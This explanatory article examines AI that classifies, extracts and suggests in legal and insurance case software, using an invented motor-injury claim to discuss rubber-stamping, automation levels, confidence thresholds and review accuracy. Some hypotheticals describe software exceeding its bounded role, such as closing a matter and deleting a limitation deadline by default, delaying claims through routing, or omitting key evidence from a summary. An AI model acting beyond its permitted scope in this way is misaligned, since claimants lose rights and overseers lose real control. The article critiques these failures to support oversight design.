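# AI that classifies, extracts and suggests in legal and insurance case software, and leaves the decision to people

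## How case platforms work and what AI is allowed to do in them

A case platform is software in which a law firm or insurer keeps each case's documents, events, deadlines, tasks and correspondence, so that everyone working on the case uses the same record. Vendors now build artificial intelligence (AI) into these platforms, and much of it does one of three limited jobs. Classification assigns an incoming item to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "court document" or "medical report". Extraction copies facts from a document into named fields, such as date of loss or policy number. Suggestion proposes an action, amount or draft text, which has no effect until a person adopts it.

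Bounded-scope AI is AI that its designers have limited to classifying, extracting and suggesting. It has no power to decide a case or to act outside the file. A decision here means the step that determines what happens to a person's claim or case, such as paying, refusing, settling or filing. Formally, everything before that step is preparation. The hard question about these tools is how much the preparation shapes the decision.

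### One accident, two records

In an invented example, Daniel Pope drives into the back of Ruth Keller's car at a red light on 3 March, in an American state where the driver at fault pays for the injuries. Keller's neck starts to hurt the next morning and keeps hurting. Pope has a liability policy. The Institutes' *The Claim Function* explains that under such a policy the insurer promises to pay the damages for which the policyholder is legally liable, up to the policy's limit, and to defend him against the claim. Because Keller has no contract with that insurer, hers is a third-party claim; a claim on her own policy would be a first-party claim. The Utah Insurance Department's *Filing an Auto Claim* warns drivers in her position that the insurer's primary obligation is to its own policyholder. Keller hires a law firm, which keeps its own record of the collision, separate from the insurer's.

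The insurer's record begins when Pope telephones. Insurers call this initial report the first notice of loss. Guidewire's *Insurance Claims Management Software*, the product page for a widely used insurers' platform, lists the steps that usually follow, in order: intake, assignment, evaluation, reserve and payment, negotiation, closure. Fixed rules in the platform assign the claim to a claims handler, whom Americans call an adjuster. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, defines an adjuster as a person who investigates claims and recommends settlement options.

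The handler has to answer two questions that people outside insurance often confuse. The first is coverage, which depends on whether the policy was in force on 3 March and whether any exclusion applies to the accident. The second is liability, which is whether Pope is legally responsible for Keller's injury. If Pope was not at fault, the insurer may owe Keller nothing even if the policy covers Pope completely. Liability can take a while to settle, and the Idaho Department of Insurance tells claimants not to expect a date immediately, since the insurer may need time to gather and review information. Meanwhile, the handler sets a reserve, say $20,000, which is the amount the insurer puts aside for what it expects the claim to cost. This is an internal estimate that Keller's lawyers do not normally see.

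On the other side, the law firm opens a matter, which is a firm's word for one piece of work for one client. The firm adds the police report, the photographs, the medical records and every letter to it. The firm also enters deadlines. The most dangerous one to miss is the last day on which Keller may sue, in this example two years after the accident. When Keller's treatment ends, the firm adds up her medical bills ($14,200) and lost wages ($3,100) and writes a demand letter. The letter sets out the facts, the argument that Pope is liable, the injury and the sum for which Keller would settle, $60,000. Firms produce these letters in bulk. When Filevine, which sells a platform to personal injury firms, launched an AI service for drafting them in 2023, it said its customers produced more than 100,000 a month.

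The insurer receives the letter and its attachments as a demand package, and the handler must now value the claim. *Bringing Additional AI-powered Capabilities to Third Party Casualty Claims* (Alling, 2025) describes the job from the viewpoint of CCC, a claims software company. A handler has hundreds of these claims at a time, each with hundreds or even thousands of pages, and must judge whether the treatment was reasonable and necessary and whether the accident caused the need for it. Pope's insurer offers $24,000. Keller's lawyer advises her, but she decides whether to settle. If the two sides agree on a figure, she signs a release giving up any further claim and the insurer pays. If they do not, the firm files a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and the court opens a docket, its running list of the filings and orders in the case. The judge then issues a scheduling order with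 dates for exchanging evidence, for motions and for trial. The firm and the defence lawyers whom the insurer hires for Pope enter those dates in their calendars, and a side that misses one may lose a good case.

### What the AI may produce, and what it may not do

Many of the newer functions run on a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next fragment well, and then train it further to follow instructions. If a user gives such a model Keller's hospital record and asks for every date of treatment, it will usually return a good list. But the model generates the list by predicting likely text, which does not guarantee that every date appears in the record. A fluent but false output is called a hallucination. The same model can choose a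 label, fill a field or draft a letter, so one product often does all three. Developers train older, narrower classification tools on documents that people have already sorted by hand. *Legal AI Use Case Radar 2024 Report* (Meisenbacher, Machner and colleagues, 2024) describes this method in its catalogue of 34 legal uses of AI.

The bounded design permits a label, a filled field or a suggestion, and keeps all of them inside the file. It withholds the power to refuse a claim, to pay one, to accept an offer, to file anything with a court, to send anything to anyone, and to change a deadline. Permissions and approval steps in the software are supposed to enforce those limits. In Keller's case the division looks like this:

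| Moment in the claim | What the AI may produce | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pope's report reaches the insurer | The label "first notice of loss"; date of loss and policy number in their fields | Confirms coverage and sets the reserve |
| The demand package arrives | A list of treatments and bills; a draft summary; a suggested settlement range | Values the claim, then pays, refuses or makes an offer |
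| The offer reaches the law firm | The label "settlement offer"; the amount and expiry date; a draft letter to Keller | The lawyer advises and sends the letter; Keller accepts or declines |
| The firm decides to sue | A draft complaint | The lawyer signs and files it |
| The court issues a scheduling order | The label "court document"; draft calendar entries | Checks the dates and enters them |

The software is not allowed to change deadlines because people act on the calendar without checking the court's order. If it moves the last day for suing from 3 March to 3 May and nobody notices, Keller loses her claim, just as she would if someone had decided to drop it.

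### What current platforms offer

Clio, whose platform serves law firms, documents how the scheduling function works. A user uploads a court notice or a scheduling order of up to 20 pages. The AI classifies the document, because the type determines how it calculates the dates, then extracts the events and lists them as drafts. The user can hover over each draft to see the passage it came from, which is called a source link. A tag marks any date that the software calculated from another event. Events are added to the calendar only after the user clicks to approve them. Clio warns that the function does not apply local court rules for counting days. If Pope's lawyers have 21 days from service to answer the complaint, and the local rule extends a period that ends on a holiday, the draft date can be wrong even though the AI has copied every word correctly.

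Clio says in *Legal AI software that works across your clients, matters, and firm* that advice and strategy stay with the lawyer, who must also approve anything important, such as a bill or a client update. The company also advertises AI that answers callers and books consultations at any hour, which goes well beyond preparing a file for review. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the limits on some of a product's AI functions apply to all of them.

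The insurer's counterpart is the Insurance Copilot, which Allianz introduced for motor claims in Austria in 2024. It summarises the claim and the contract, compares the claim with invoices and accounts of the incident, points out discrepancies, suggests next steps and drafts emails. According to Allianz, the claims handler verifies the information and makes the final decision on coverage and payouts. Allianz says the tool helps customers get the full value of their policies. The company also lists reduced overpayment as a benefit, so a claimant like Keller has some reason to ask which discrepancies the tool points out most readily.

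SmartAdvocate, another law-firm vendor, is blunter about the limits. It says its built-in AI does not weigh evidence, assess legal risk or decide what matters most in a case. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the summaries the product writes, because a program that reduces 400 pages of medical records to two leaves out nearly everything. All these companies are describing their own products, and none of them says in those descriptions how often a handler or lawyer changes what the AI proposes.

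EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries, which gives some idea of how common this cautious pattern is. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still testing concepts, and 64% of the uses they reported were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports or drafting emails. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, summarise the same findings for the law firm RPC and note a limited appetite for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions and choose the next step themselves.

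Insurers' interest in automating more of the claims process may be growing. Guidewire (2026) launched a framework in August for building agents that run multi-step insurance processes automatically. It also launched a voice agent, so far in restricted release, that takes the first notice of loss from the claimant. Allianz already automates some claims fully and leaves the payment decision to a person on others. In Australia it uses seven agents on claims for spoiled food worth less than 500 Australian dollars. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the agents check coverage, weather records and signs of fraud and work out an amount, and then a person decides on payment. An Allianz executive calls human involvement a core principle across all the company's AI applications. Yet Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of its German pet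 insurance claims in 2025 were fully automated, with people taking the cases in which the system was uncertain. The industry calls handling a claim from receipt to payment with no human step straight-through processing. Insurers can therefore choose, for each kind of claim, whether to leave the decision to a person. A motor injury claim, with its disputed facts and thousands of pages, is very different from a vet's bill.

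### Why the design stops short of deciding

Part of the reason is that somebody has to answer for the result. The lawyer who signs Keller's complaint is responsible to the court and the client for its contents, whoever or whatever drafted it. Clio's summary of Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's ethics guidance on the subject, covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, supervision and reasonable fees. A lawyer cannot supervise work that has already been sent. Insurers also have legal duties. In Minnesota, an insurer may not refuse a liability claim merely because its own driver has failed to cooperate; it needs an independent evaluation of the available evidence that indicates no liability. A program that refused Keller's claim because Pope had stopped returning calls would put the insurer in breach.

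The models are also more reliable at some tasks than others. *How to Evaluate AI Case Management Software for Your Law Firm* (2026), by the legal AI company Harvey, calls high-volume document review dependable and fully autonomous management of a matter still early. It adds that where training data are sparse, accuracy can fall so far that checking the output uses up the time saved. Because Harvey wants to sell software, these admissions carry more weight than its praise. The insurers in the EIOPA survey named hallucination more often than any other risk. Legal professionals seem to make a similar distinction between tasks. When Meisenbacher and colleagues asked them to rate the ethical, legal and societal concerns that different uses raise, tracking changes between versions of a file scored 2.10 and assessing legal risk scored 3.30. These ratings reflect perceptions, not measured error rates.

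The most persuasive reason is that a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong label. Suppose a model gets 2 of every 100 outputs wrong. Over 1,000 labels, that makes 20 misfiled documents, and if each takes five minutes to correct, the office loses 100 minutes. Over 1,000 refusals, 20 people are turned away who should have been paid. If each claim was worth the $24,000 that the insurer offered Keller, they lose $480,000 in total, and some will give up rather than contest the refusal.

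People make such mistakes without AI. PropertyCasualty360's *2 insurance companies fined in Minnesota for failure to settle* (2017) reports that the state's Commerce Department found significant compliance concerns in 41 third-party motor claims at American Family and seven at Bristol West. The companies reopened the claims only after the department intervened. A refusal is the clearest example of an adverse decision, but the term also covers reducing or delaying what the person asked for. The person affected usually has to work to get the decision reversed.

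The argument for using AI where mistakes are easy to correct assumes that somebody catches them in time. If the software files the scan of Keller's neck under "invoice" and nobody opens it, the handler values her injury without the best evidence of it, and the offer reflects an error that would have taken five minutes to correct.

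## Preparing a decision and making one

A handler decides the amount of Keller's offer, but the misfiled scan still lowers it. Dividing the work into preparation and decision is too coarse to show how this happens. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a finer division as a basis for choosing which parts of a job to automate and how far.

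### Four stages of the work

Their model has four stages. The first is acquiring information, which means collecting and ordering what comes in. The second is analysing it, which means combining the pieces and inferring something that no single piece contains. In the third, a person or a machine chooses one of the available actions, and in the fourth, a person or a machine carries it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so the first may be fully automatic and the last entirely manual.

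| Stage | In Keller's claim | What bounded-scope AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting and sorting the bills, records and letters | Classifies documents; extracts dates, names and amounts |
| Analysing it | Working out whether the collision caused the neck pain | Summarises records; calculates dates and totals; applies labels that involve a judgement |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing to make an offer, refuse or ask for more evidence | Suggests an amount, a next step or a draft letter |
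| Carrying it out | Sending the offer, paying, closing the file | Nothing |

The three jobs of bounded-scope AI do not always fall within a single stage. Copying the $14,200 figure from Keller's medical bills is acquisition, but calculating the last day to answer a complaint is analysis, even though the result appears in a field just as a copied date would. Labels vary even more, from "medical report", which describes a document, to "possible fraud", which is a conclusion about the person who sent it. A buyer who is told that a product only classifies therefore still needs to ask for the list of labels.

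For the selection stage, engineers use an older scale of ten levels by Sheridan and Verplank, which *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) reproduces. At the lowest level, a person considers the alternatives, chooses and acts. Somewhat higher, the computer offers a set of alternatives that the person may ignore. At level 6, the computer decides but gives the person time to veto the decision before it takes effect. At level 7 it acts and reports afterwards, and at level 8 it reports only if someone asks. Bounded-scope AI has to stay below level 6. An "approve" button is just below that level, because nothing happens until a person clicks it. A notice that a letter will go out at five o'clock unless somebody stops it is at level 6, although it may look similar on the screen.

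A system at a low level on the scale can still leave the person little choice. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) recounts that Parasuraman and colleagues put the cockpit alarm "pull up!" at level 4, since it suggests one action and leaves the flying to the pilots. A pilot close to the ground has no time to consider alternatives. The paper's subject is REsCUE, a program for executive coaching that picks out unusual nonverbal behaviour in the person being coached. It does all the acquiring and analysing of information and leaves selecting and carrying out an action to the coach, who interprets the cue and perhaps asks another question. That seems safe, because the coach is taking part in the conversation and can judge the cue against everything else in it. A handler who reads a two-page summary of 400 pages of medical records has much less to judge the summary against.

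Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher that models like this one may describe operators in complex systems poorly and so fail to predict what they do. The four stages are therefore useful for classifying what a product does, but are a weaker guide to whether the handler will question it.

### Who signs, and whose judgement settles the result

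Economists have studied a similar problem in organisations made up entirely of people. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who can always overrule him. If she has studied the projects herself, she picks the one she prefers. If she hasn't, she approves his recommendation because she might otherwise pick something worse. Given how little she knows, approval is her best choice rather than a sign of laziness or carelessness. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. This happens more often when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

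In the model, the superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The superior's choice prevails with probability E, and the subordinate's with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a handler has time to study one file in ten, and a program makes a proposal on every file. Then E is 0.1, e is in effect 1, and the program's proposal determines the outcome of nine claims in ten. This comparison makes the program look better than it is, because an uninformed subordinate in the model admits his ignorance and recommends doing nothing, whereas a language model will usually produce a proposal anyway.

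Whether this matters to the superior depends on how closely the proposals match what she would have chosen. Aghion and Tirole write her expected payoff as EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus a term for the effort of informing herself. B is the payoff from her own preferred project, and α is the fraction of B that she gets on average from the subordinate's preferred project. If α is 0.9, the handler who studies one file in ten still achieves 91% of B before that effort is subtracted. An insurer might be satisfied with this. But B measures value to the insurer, so the formula leaves out the loss to a claimant who receives too little because nobody read her file.

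With this distinction in hand, it is possible to write out the argument that withholding authority from AI keeps the decision human:

1. Nothing the software produces affects the claim until a person adopts it.
2. That person may reject or change any output.
3. The person knows enough about the case to tell whether the output fits it.
4. When the output does not fit, the person rejects or changes it.
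5. Therefore the result depends on the person's judgement, and the decision is human.

A buyer can check the settings to see whether a person must accept the software's outputs before they take effect, and the office's procedures to see whether staff may reject them. The formal right to reject an output does not ensure that staff know the case or act on what they know, which depends on their workload and their managers.

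Someone who almost never departs from the software's output may still satisfy every premise if the output is almost always right. For example, two offices might each have 1,000 claims. In Leeds, the software gets 10 claims wrong, and the handlers study all 1,000 files and reject those 10 proposals. In York, it gets 100 wrong, but the handlers only have time to study 100 files, picked at random, and they find and reject about 10 errors. Both offices report a rejection rate of 1%, but in York about 90 wrong results go out with a person's signature. The software has no more authority in York than in Leeds, and the handlers have the same right to refuse its proposals. But York doesn't satisfy the premise that the person knows enough about the case, and as a result it doesn't satisfy the premise that wrong outputs are rejected.

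In a real case from Poland, job centres began using a program in 2014 that assigned unemployed people to one of three profiles based on 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the profile was originally advisory and clerks could refuse it, but early statistics suggested that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. That rate would fit either Leeds or York, but the reasons for it suggest York. Most of the clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. A clerk who sees that a profile is wrong but accepts it out of fear breaks the premise about rejecting what does not fit, however well they know the case.

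In an official evaluation, 44% of the centres called profiling useless in their daily work, so the high rate of acceptance is weak evidence that clerks agreed with the results. Practice also differed between offices, although they all used the same software with the same permissions. In many offices the computer's result was in effect final, while in others clerks used the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

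A vendor's assurance that there is a "human in the loop" is weak evidence that a person makes the decision. In *Humanwashing*, a title coined by analogy with greenwashing, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that the phrase suggests safety without anyone having examined what the human does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the roles people play in running AI systems, sets a stricter condition. An overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so someone who has to click "approve" on every case but does so without real judgement does not qualify.

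A claims manager who approves everything a good junior handler proposes may still be in full control. *Rubber stamp errors*, a forum post about organisations, distinguishes a powerless rubber stamp, where the subordinate is really in charge, from a powerful one, where the subordinate never proposes anything unwelcome because he knows the superior could refuse it. The powerful kind depends on the subordinate anticipating refusal, which a program does not do. Its developers can adjust it after people reject its proposals, and a high approval rate might eventually be justified. But that requires people to read the files and reject the bad proposals first, and to keep doing so as the claims change.

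### Five practical tests

If an output takes effect when nobody acts on it, the software has made a decision, whatever the manual calls it, and the handler has at most a veto. The easiest way to check is to follow one output through the system on a day when the handler is away. Failing this test alone puts a product outside the bounded design. The other tests measure influence, which is a matter of degree.

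A person can check the software's suggestion only if they see the evidence behind it. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify instantly and at no cost, from soft information, which the other party cannot verify and can treat only as a suggestion. A date of loss with a source link is nearly hard information. A suggested settlement range of $18,000 to $26,000 with no working shown is soft, so a handler can accept or ignore it but cannot check it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for the reviewer to have the system's confidence, the main factors behind the output and its known limits at the moment of decision. These details come too late if they are only in a manual or in a log that someone opens after a complaint.

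People who depart from the software's output may face a penalty, which is often just extra work. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called IPIC that recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on the campaign group's reading of documents it obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. If an explanation takes ten minutes and an official receives 40 recommendations a day, rejecting a quarter of them takes 100 minutes. In a response quoted by the ICO, Britain's information regulator, the Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff accept or reject them, and that it sets no targets for either.

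Both accounts can be true, since a target is only one way to discourage rejection. In August 2025 the group submitted its 94-page *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the regulator. According to Computer Weekly, the group argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It is sensible to ask caseworkers for reasons when they reject a recommendation. Also asking for reasons when they accept one would remove the imbalance, though it would slow everyone down.

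As Leeds and York show, the rate at which staff reject the AI's output means little until someone compares it with the AI's error rate. An office can estimate the error rate by giving a random sample of files to a second handler who has not seen the AI's output, then looking into the disagreements. It should sample its busiest weeks, because *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that case-by-case approval degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may also keep the rejection rate low even when staff have plenty of time.

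Some decisions are harder to undo than others. Lost money is fairly easy to restore, but lost time is not, and a signed release generally ends the claim. Privacy International also found that officials using IPIC have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. If accepting a recommendation leads to enforcement against someone, officials should have longer to reconsider it, because that choice does more harm.

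Undoing a result also requires somebody to notice it, so a reversal procedure that depends on the claimant's objection is of little use to someone who does not know there is anything to object to. In Poland, unemployed people had no right to learn how the program had arrived at their profile, or to demand that a person intervene. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes research on oversight because it usually focuses on the professional who operates the system and neglects the person affected, and these tests mostly do the same.

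### Where the line is hard to draw

Suppose the insurer's software labels Keller's demand package "complex injury", and the platform sends such claims to a queue that takes nine weeks instead of two. Although nobody has refused her claim, the delay is an adverse decision that no person made, and the handler who eventually opens the file cannot undo it. Something similar happened to Poles in the least favoured profile, who could apply for help but received little. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that in many cases the profiles became barriers to particular kinds of assistance, and that the rules made a profile hard to change. The label on Keller's claim would only prepare a decision if a person confirmed the routing on the day the package arrived, or if both queues moved at the same speed.

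A fraud flag is harder to classify, because it can prepare a decision or make one depending on how it is presented and used. If the flag lists two earlier claims made from the same telephone number, the handler can check them and may find that Keller shares the number with her mother. A bare score of 87 gives the handler nothing to check. Handlers also have a reason to defer to the flag, because the office will remember if they clear a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, but may never notice if they question an honest claimant for a month. If the flag stops payment until an investigator removes it, the software has imposed a delay by itself. It has not done so if the flag only adds a note to the file, though the note may still strongly influence the handler.

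An incomplete summary can do as much damage and still pass most of the tests. Keller's records contain a doctor's note from January, on page 212, recording full movement in her neck and no pain. This is good evidence that the collision in March caused the injury. The AI leaves the note out of a two-page summary, and the handler, suspecting an old neck problem, offers $15,000 instead of $24,000. The summary had no effect until the handler relied on it, and the handler was free to reject it without penalty. Counting rejections would not reveal the omission, because nobody rejects a summary for lacking a sentence they have never seen. Source links would not reveal it either, because they lead only from sentences in the summary to the record. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* points out that a system can shape a judgement by redistributing attention and confidence,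 even when an operator remains responsible for it. Here the handler never looked at page 212. The insurer can correct the offer only until Keller signs the release.

When a handler sends an AI-drafted refusal unchanged, the order of events matters more than the wording in judging who made the decision. A handler who read the file, decided that Pope was not at fault and then asked for a letter made the decision, even if the AI wrote every word. A handler who opened the file to find a refusal already drafted, and sent it 40 seconds later, only signed it. The two letters may be identical, but the platform's log can often be used to distinguish them if it records when the handler opened the evidence and when the draft first appeared. Forty seconds may be enough for a claim on a policy that expired a year before the accident, but it is far too little for a disputed neck injury.

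The reminder that closes a file by default is the clearest failure among these functions, though it looks the most harmless. Keller's law firm receives a notice that her matter has had no activity for 90 days and will close on Friday unless someone objects. Her lawyer is in court all week. On Friday the platform closes the matter and removes its dates from the calendar, including the last day for suing. Reopening the matter takes one click, but if nobody does it before 3 March two years after the accident, Keller can no longer bring her claim. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the computer decides but a person has a chance to veto the decision. The same reminder would be a suggestion if the matter stayed open until someone chose to close it, though the list of idle files would be longer.

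## Classifying documents and events

Classification comes before the other two jobs because the label on an incoming item determines who sees it and how soon. Suppose the court's scheduling order in Keller's case reaches her law firm as an email attachment called scan_0042.pdf. The platform converts the page images to text. A model then picks one label from a list that the firm has set, such as "court document", "medical report", "bill", "settlement offer" or "other". It returns the label with a score, say 0.93, for how likely the label is to be right. An ordinary rule, with no AI in it, then decides where the order goes. If the label is "court document" and the score is at least 0.90, the person who keeps the calendar gets a task for the same day. If the score is lower, the order goes to a queue that somebody sorts by hand.

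Platforms can label events in the same way. When Keller leaves a voicemail mentioning a new surgeon, the label "change in treatment" might prompt a request for the surgeon's records. A rule that acts on a label can fail even when the label is right, for instance if it still sends court documents to a colleague who has left. An office testing a classifier should therefore check that a few documents reach the right person.

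A good model cannot make up for a bad list of labels. Meisenbacher and colleagues give "contract", "state law", "court decision" and "statement of claim" as examples, and mention that a classifier can go on to finer categories, such as types of contract. A coarse list is easy to apply but may not separate documents that need different rules. For example, "court document" covers both a scheduling order with a dozen dates and a receipt for a filing fee. A very fine list requires the model to make distinctions that experienced staff would disagree about. The list also needs an "other" label, so that a letter from Keller's landlord goes to a person instead of being forced into the closest category. This only works if someone clears the queue of "other" documents.

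### Trained classifiers and prompted models

Trained classifiers, the older kind, learn from hand-sorted documents and usually give each label a separate score. A prompted language model works instead from written instructions. Large lawsuits already have suitable instructions in the review protocol, sometimes dozens of pages long, that senior lawyers write to tell junior lawyers how to label each document. *Beyond the Bar* tested GPT-4 with such a protocol and describes itself as the first study of this kind on a live legal matter.

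Prompting a model is quicker to set up than training a classifier, and easier to change. To add a label for surgeons' invoices, the firm adds a sentence to the prompt, whereas a trained classifier needs a few hundred invoices that someone has sorted. But a prompted model often gives only one rough score, and it can return a label that isn't on the list, so the platform has to check for that. Trained classifiers are also very cheap to run once the examples exist.

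### How high accuracy hides missed deadlines

Suppose a large firm receives 10,000 documents a month, of which 100 are court papers with deadlines. It tests a classifier on a month of documents that staff have already sorted:

| | Labelled as a court paper | Labelled as something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court papers with deadlines | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All other documents | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |

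Accuracy is the share of documents with the right label, here 99.4%. Recall is the share of real court papers that the classifier finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of the documents it labels as court papers that really are court papers, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Despite its 99.4% accuracy, the classifier missed 20 papers with deadlines in a month. A program that never used the court label would have 99% accuracy and miss all 100.

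Suppose a second product finds 98 of the court papers but also puts the court label on 150 other documents. Its precision is only 40%, and its accuracy is 98.5%, which is worse than that of the program that never uses the label. The firm should still buy it, because 18 fewer court papers end up in the wrong queue, and dismissing 150 false alarms at 30 seconds each takes 75 minutes.

Recall is harder to measure than precision in daily use, because staff see false alarms, while a missed court paper stays among thousands of documents that nobody is searching. The firm could find many of the missing court papers by comparing its own record with the court's docket every week, but it has no such list for medical reports.

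### Choosing a confidence threshold

The 0.90 in the firm's rule is a confidence threshold, the score below which an output goes to a person instead of taking effect automatically. Researchers call a classifier that can abstain a selective classifier. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces one version of this approach, which weighs the penalty for a wrong answer against the penalty for not answering, to a 1970 paper by Chow.

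If a label is right with probability p, a mistake takes E minutes to fix and a check takes R minutes, then accepting the label unchecked leads to (1 − p)E minutes of correction on average. That is less than R when p is above 1 − R/E. With a one-minute check and a mistake that takes 20 minutes to fix, the threshold is 0.95.

The same reasoning gives a much stricter threshold for court papers. If missing one creates 40 hours of work for a lawyer, a one-minute check saves time on average whenever the chance that the document is a court paper is above 1 in 2,400. Trusting any model's scores to that degree would be unwise. A fixed rule that a person opens everything from a court's address, whatever its label, is safer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes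 separate thresholds for different classes. A case platform could add these thresholds with a few extra settings.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much work a lower error rate costs. They use the term coverage for the share of items that the classifier accepts, and selective risk for the error rate among those items. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, their network got about 6.5% wrong when it had to answer every time. With thresholds set for lower error rates, the results on fresh pictures were:

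| Target error | Pictures accepted | Error among accepted pictures | Pictures left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 15.3% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% |

Lowering the error target from 5% to 1% cuts the error to about a fifth and leaves a person with about five times as many pictures to handle. Letters and invoices will give different figures but the same trade-off. The method also sets the threshold so that the true error rate stays below a stated bound, with 99.9% probability in these experiments. That guarantee assumes that new items come from the same population as the sample used to set the threshold, which isn't true when a motor injury firm takes on its first medical negligence cases.

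A threshold can perform worse in use than it did when an office set it, even if the work hasn't obviously changed. In *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026), a system with thresholds tuned on one set of legal clauses decided about 97% of that set automatically, with an error rate of 0.17%. On the test set, it decided 98.6% automatically, and the error rate was 1.2%. Another version made no errors in its automatic decisions on the first set but got about 3% wrong on the second. Sending the hardest 2–4% of clauses to a person also made little difference to the overall error, because a plain classifier that answered every time was wrong only 1–3% of the time.

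A small error rate can still mean many mistakes. Suppose the firm's platform accepts 8,000 of the 10,000 documents automatically and staff check the other 2,000. If 0.5% of the accepted labels are wrong, there are 40 mistakes a month that nobody sees. Raising the threshold until the platform accepts only 6,000, with 0.2% wrong, would reduce that to 12. Staff would then check 2,000 more documents a month, which would take about 33 hours at a minute each.

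Whether avoiding 28 mistakes is worth 33 hours depends on which mistakes they are. The error rate would be 0.5% whether the 40 mistakes were all bills filed as medical reports or involved 40 of the month's 100 court papers. A small random sample will not reliably show which kinds of mistakes are being made, because a sample of 200 accepted documents would contain one mistake on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

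### When the score is unreliable

A confidence threshold only works if wrong labels tend to get lower scores than right ones. When a language model is asked for its confidence, it generates the number by predicting likely text, as it does the rest of its answer, and "95%" is plausible text whether or not the label is correct.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares ways of choosing which of a model's answers to financial questions a person should review. One uses P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. Another uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. When reviewers could look at 20% of the answers, the probe caught more of the errors than P(True), by 7.5 percentage points for one small model and 12 points for another. A law firm that rents a model through a vendor usually has no access to its internal activity, so it would depend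 on the vendor to build such a probe.

A model that misreads something once will often misread it the same way again, so agreement between its answers can mislead. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) reports a test in which Claude and GPT models classified 86 research papers from their titles and abstracts. Two runs of Claude, one with slightly more information, agreed on how 76 of the papers arranged people and AI into teams, but no run of either model got more than 50 of those labels right.

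An office calibrates the scores by comparing them with results. Suppose staff label 500 documents that scored 0.95, without seeing the model's answers, and the office finds that the model got 425 right. A score of 0.95 then means that the label is right 85% of the time, and the office adjusts its threshold accordingly. It should repeat this for each label that matters and whenever the vendor changes the model. However, calibration cannot help if right and wrong labels get the same score, because the office then knows that 15% of those labels are wrong but not which ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that a threshold needs only a sensible ranking, so the office should first check whether wrong labels tend to score lower than right ones.

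### Document review in litigation

The longest record of measured classification in law comes from lawsuits in which one side must hand over the documents the other has requested, which lawyers call responsive. In technology-assisted review, software learns from documents that lawyers have labelled, then ranks or labels the rest. Its best-known defence is a 2011 article in the *Richmond Journal of Law & Technology*, in which Grossman and Cormack argued that the method can give better results with less work than having people read every document. They drew on a 2009 exercise with 569,034 emails. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, restate the results, which ranged from 67.3% precision with 86.5% recall to 88.4% precision with 69.2% recall. The search was hard because typically only about 6 emails in 1,000 were responsive.

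Prompted models now do the same work. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested a product called aiR for Review on 1,600 documents from a closed regulatory matter. Two lawyers who had led the original review relabelled them all to provide the correct answers. The tool's recall was 83.9% and its precision 84.7%. It also labelled 368 documents "borderline". Counting those as responsive raised recall to 96.2% but lowered precision to 58.4%, because only 69 of them were responsive. The tool failed to process another 16 documents, nine of which were responsive, a higher proportion than in the whole sample. That is a small number, but it is a good reason to read whatever the software could not label.

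A larger comparison by the same law firm, Redgrave, was disputed this year. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. One lawyer prompted aiR, while a team of 24 reviewed documents in the order suggested by a trained classifier. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and found 73 responsive. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that aiR had 88% recall and 29% precision, while the team had 64% recall and 39% precision. The AI review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, and the team's review took about 1,123 hours. Keeling published this account on the blog of the company that sells aiR.

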